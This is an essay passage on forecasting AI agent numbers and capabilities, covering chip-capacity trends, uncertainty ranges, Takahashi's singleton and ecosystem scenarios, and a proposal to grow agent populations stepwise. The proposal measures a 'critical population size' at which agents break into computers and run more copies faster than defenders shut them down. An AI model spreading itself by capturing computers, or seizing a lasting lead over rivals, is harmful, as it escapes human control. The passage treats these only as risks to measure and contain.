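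Epoch AI observes in *AI in 2030* that chip makers' stock market value implies that investors expect AI to generate over a trillion dollars a year. That expectation helps finance data centres before the revenue exists. Conversely, if chip buyers take Li and Bye's warning of a glut seriously and cut their orders, there may be no glut, and far fewer agents than the forecast allowed for.

One way to deal with this is to make forecasts conditional, such as "If memory factories ship what they plan to, and companies use 40 per cent of the chips for inference, there will be capacity to run this many agents." Such a forecast remains useful even if companies change their plans, because anyone who later checks it can see whether the calculation was wrong or people decided differently.

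Many of the forecasts also come from people who stand to gain from the growth. In 2013, Janna Anderson of Elon University helped survey more than 1,600 experts about the internet of things. She found that people who marketed it, or whose income depended on it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions. A company's stake in the growth is a reason to check its assumptions carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false.

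### The case for continuing trends

Epoch AI argues that forecasters should start by finding out how a quantity has grown recently and why, then assume that the trend will continue unless there is an obvious reason to think otherwise. Its best example is the largest training run of 2024, whose size one could have predicted fairly accurately from the trend in 2020. But this is a test in hindsight, and it is easier to pick out a reliable trend after it has lasted.

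In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecast that the installed capacity of AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year. In the year to mid-2026, peak computing power grew 2.6-fold, but the capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI also put the trend in AI companies' revenue at threefold growth, and Li and Bye later put it at fivefold.

Epoch AI expected that AI could solve hard mathematical tests such as FrontierMath as early as 2027. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of that test, and that Epoch AI then declared it saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Another forecast was that AI would solve SWE-bench, a set of software faults, in 2026. This is hard to judge because Epoch AI now rates its main version as flawed.

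Most of the device forecasts were too high, but most of these were too low, so forecasters can't correct for past errors by lowering every new estimate.

Once AI has begun to improve at a task, more computing usually brings further improvement. But Epoch AI acknowledges that its method fails when models still score no better than chance, because nobody can tell how much more computing they need. *AI in 2030* gives the example of proving a substantial new theorem without help, a task on which there had been little visible progress. Epoch AI thought this might plausibly happen before 2030 but could not say when. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had very probably proved such a theorem, although people guided the exchange of results between groups.

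Trends are also more reliable for averages than for single systems. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, training compute explains slightly less than half of the variation in models' scores. A forecaster can therefore predict the general rise in scores correctly and still be far off on the next model's score.

### Margins that widen every year

Genewein and colleagues are more doubtful about long projections. They warn that with exponential growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that the middle estimate may then be of little use for decisions. Suppose there are 100 million agents today and their number will multiply by between 2 and 4 every year.

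| Years ahead | Lowest number | Highest number | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 400 million | 2 |
| 2 | 400 million | 1.6 billion | 4 |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 102 billion | 32 |
| 10 | 102 billion | 105 trillion | 1,024 |

The range widens this fast because the forecast growth rate is wrong in the same direction every year, as happens when a forecaster has misunderstood what drives growth. If the forecaster understands the drivers but can't foresee each year's luck, fast and slow years occur at random and partly cancel out, so the range after ten years is only about ninefold.

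Published growth rates differ enough to change projections substantially. Genewein and colleagues use threefold yearly growth in the efficiency of AI software, but also cite an estimate of sixfold. The higher rate gives four times as much effective computing power as the lower one after two years, and about a thousand times as much after ten.

Even a wide range of estimates can rule out some futures. If the cost of a fixed AI job falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $240,000 in six years. If the fall stops after five years, the cost will stay at about $1 million. If the cost only halves each year, it will reach about $1 million in ten years. In each case, many ordinary companies could afford work that only governments and the largest firms can afford now. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that machine work of today's quality will probably become a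 widely available commodity, even if their estimates are off by some orders of magnitude.

This reply is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the range. The table above excludes fewer than 3.2 billion agents in five years only because it assumes that growth never drops below twofold. Even if IBM had allowed for a tenfold error either way in its forecast of a trillion connected devices, its range would have started at 100 billion. The highest count a year after the forecast's target date was 17.6 billion.

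### Scenarios instead of numbers

Some of the most important questions can't be answered with a number. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) describes four possible outcomes and asks what would lead to each, without predicting which will happen.

- *Singleton*: one AI system improves until it has an effective answer to anything its rivals can do.
- *Multipolar*: such a lead is possible, but treaties, politics or competition prevent it.
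- *Ecosystem*: no system can get that far ahead, and many agents come to depend on one another.
- *Upper bound*: machines never learn to act without human instructions.

The ecosystem comes closest to a large population of interacting specialists. Takahashi compares it to the internet and power grids, which people can't switch off because too much depends on them. He also says, citing earlier work by Yamakawa, that nobody can predict how the whole will behave if the agents or their connections are complex enough.

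Takahashi argues that adding computing power or copies may not be enough to create a singleton. To stay ahead, a system has to predict what its rivals will do, and many prediction problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra variable doubles the work, a thousand times as much computing power can handle only about ten more variables. Copies in different places also need time to exchange information and agree. A system with a temporary lead could still make it permanent if it was lucky and used the lead quickly enough.

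This approach is useful when a decision depends more on the kind of future than on the number of agents. A government that expects an ecosystem might require essential services to keep working when agents fail, whether there are 100 million agents or 100 billion. But Takahashi gives no probabilities or dates, so an electricity company can't use his scenarios to decide how many power stations to build. The scenarios also can't be proved wrong the way a forecast can, because almost any number of agents would be compatible with an ecosystem.

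### Enlarging populations in steps

To reduce the need for extrapolation, Crawley and Tanaka propose that AI companies enlarge populations gradually in controlled environments and measure how abilities change at each size before putting populations of that size to use. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once, but its published tests of groups on tasks related to computer security stop at 16 agents, so extrapolating from those tests to 10,000 agents would span more than nine doublings.

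To estimate the critical population size, a company would measure how often break-ins succeed at each population size, how many more agents the captured computers could run, and how fast defenders shut agents down. It would then keep its own populations below the critical size. It would have to repeat these measurements for every new generation of models, because the critical size could be smaller for more capable agents.

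For pandoc, all four curves predict between 56.0 and 56.4 per cent for 2,048 agents, so the next doubling is easy to predict without knowing which curve is right. A company that repeatedly doubled the population from 16 to 16,384 would also use only about twice as many agents across all the steps as in the final one.

Each step provides only a little information about the long-run curve, and a new form of cooperation could appear at the next size, as happened at 128 agents in the pandoc runs. The method also works only if someone controls the population. One company can decide how many agents share a task, but the world total results from the separate decisions of many companies and users. If companies stay below an estimated threshold, nobody will find out whether the estimate was right.

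### What looks predictable for one or two years

The capacity of the world's chips is probably the easiest quantity to predict, to within a factor of about two. New memory factories take years to build, and most of the chips that will run agents in two years will come from production manufacturers are already planning. The main uncertainty is how much of the chips' rated performance companies achieve in practice. The number of very large models is also fairly predictable, since Epoch AI's method was off by only five models on average when tested two years ahead.

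An organisation that counts its own concurrent agents the same way every quarter can probably forecast next year's number to within a factor of a few. Forecasts of the number of agents worldwide are unlikely to be that accurate, because published figures for 2026 already differ by a factor of about a thousand.

For joint work, researchers can predict the effect of doubling a group on a task they have already tested at several group sizes, provided the model and tools stay the same. A better model may change the result more than the extra agents do. Present data are not enough to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase, even for pandoc. They are also not enough to predict the critical size of a population, because small changes in the measured gain from collaboration can move it from under a hundred to over ten thousand.

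The hardest thing to predict, even a year ahead, is when agents will first succeed at something they can't yet do at all. Decisions to pause training, restrict agents or cut spending are almost as hard to predict, and they can take effect much faster than a new factory can.
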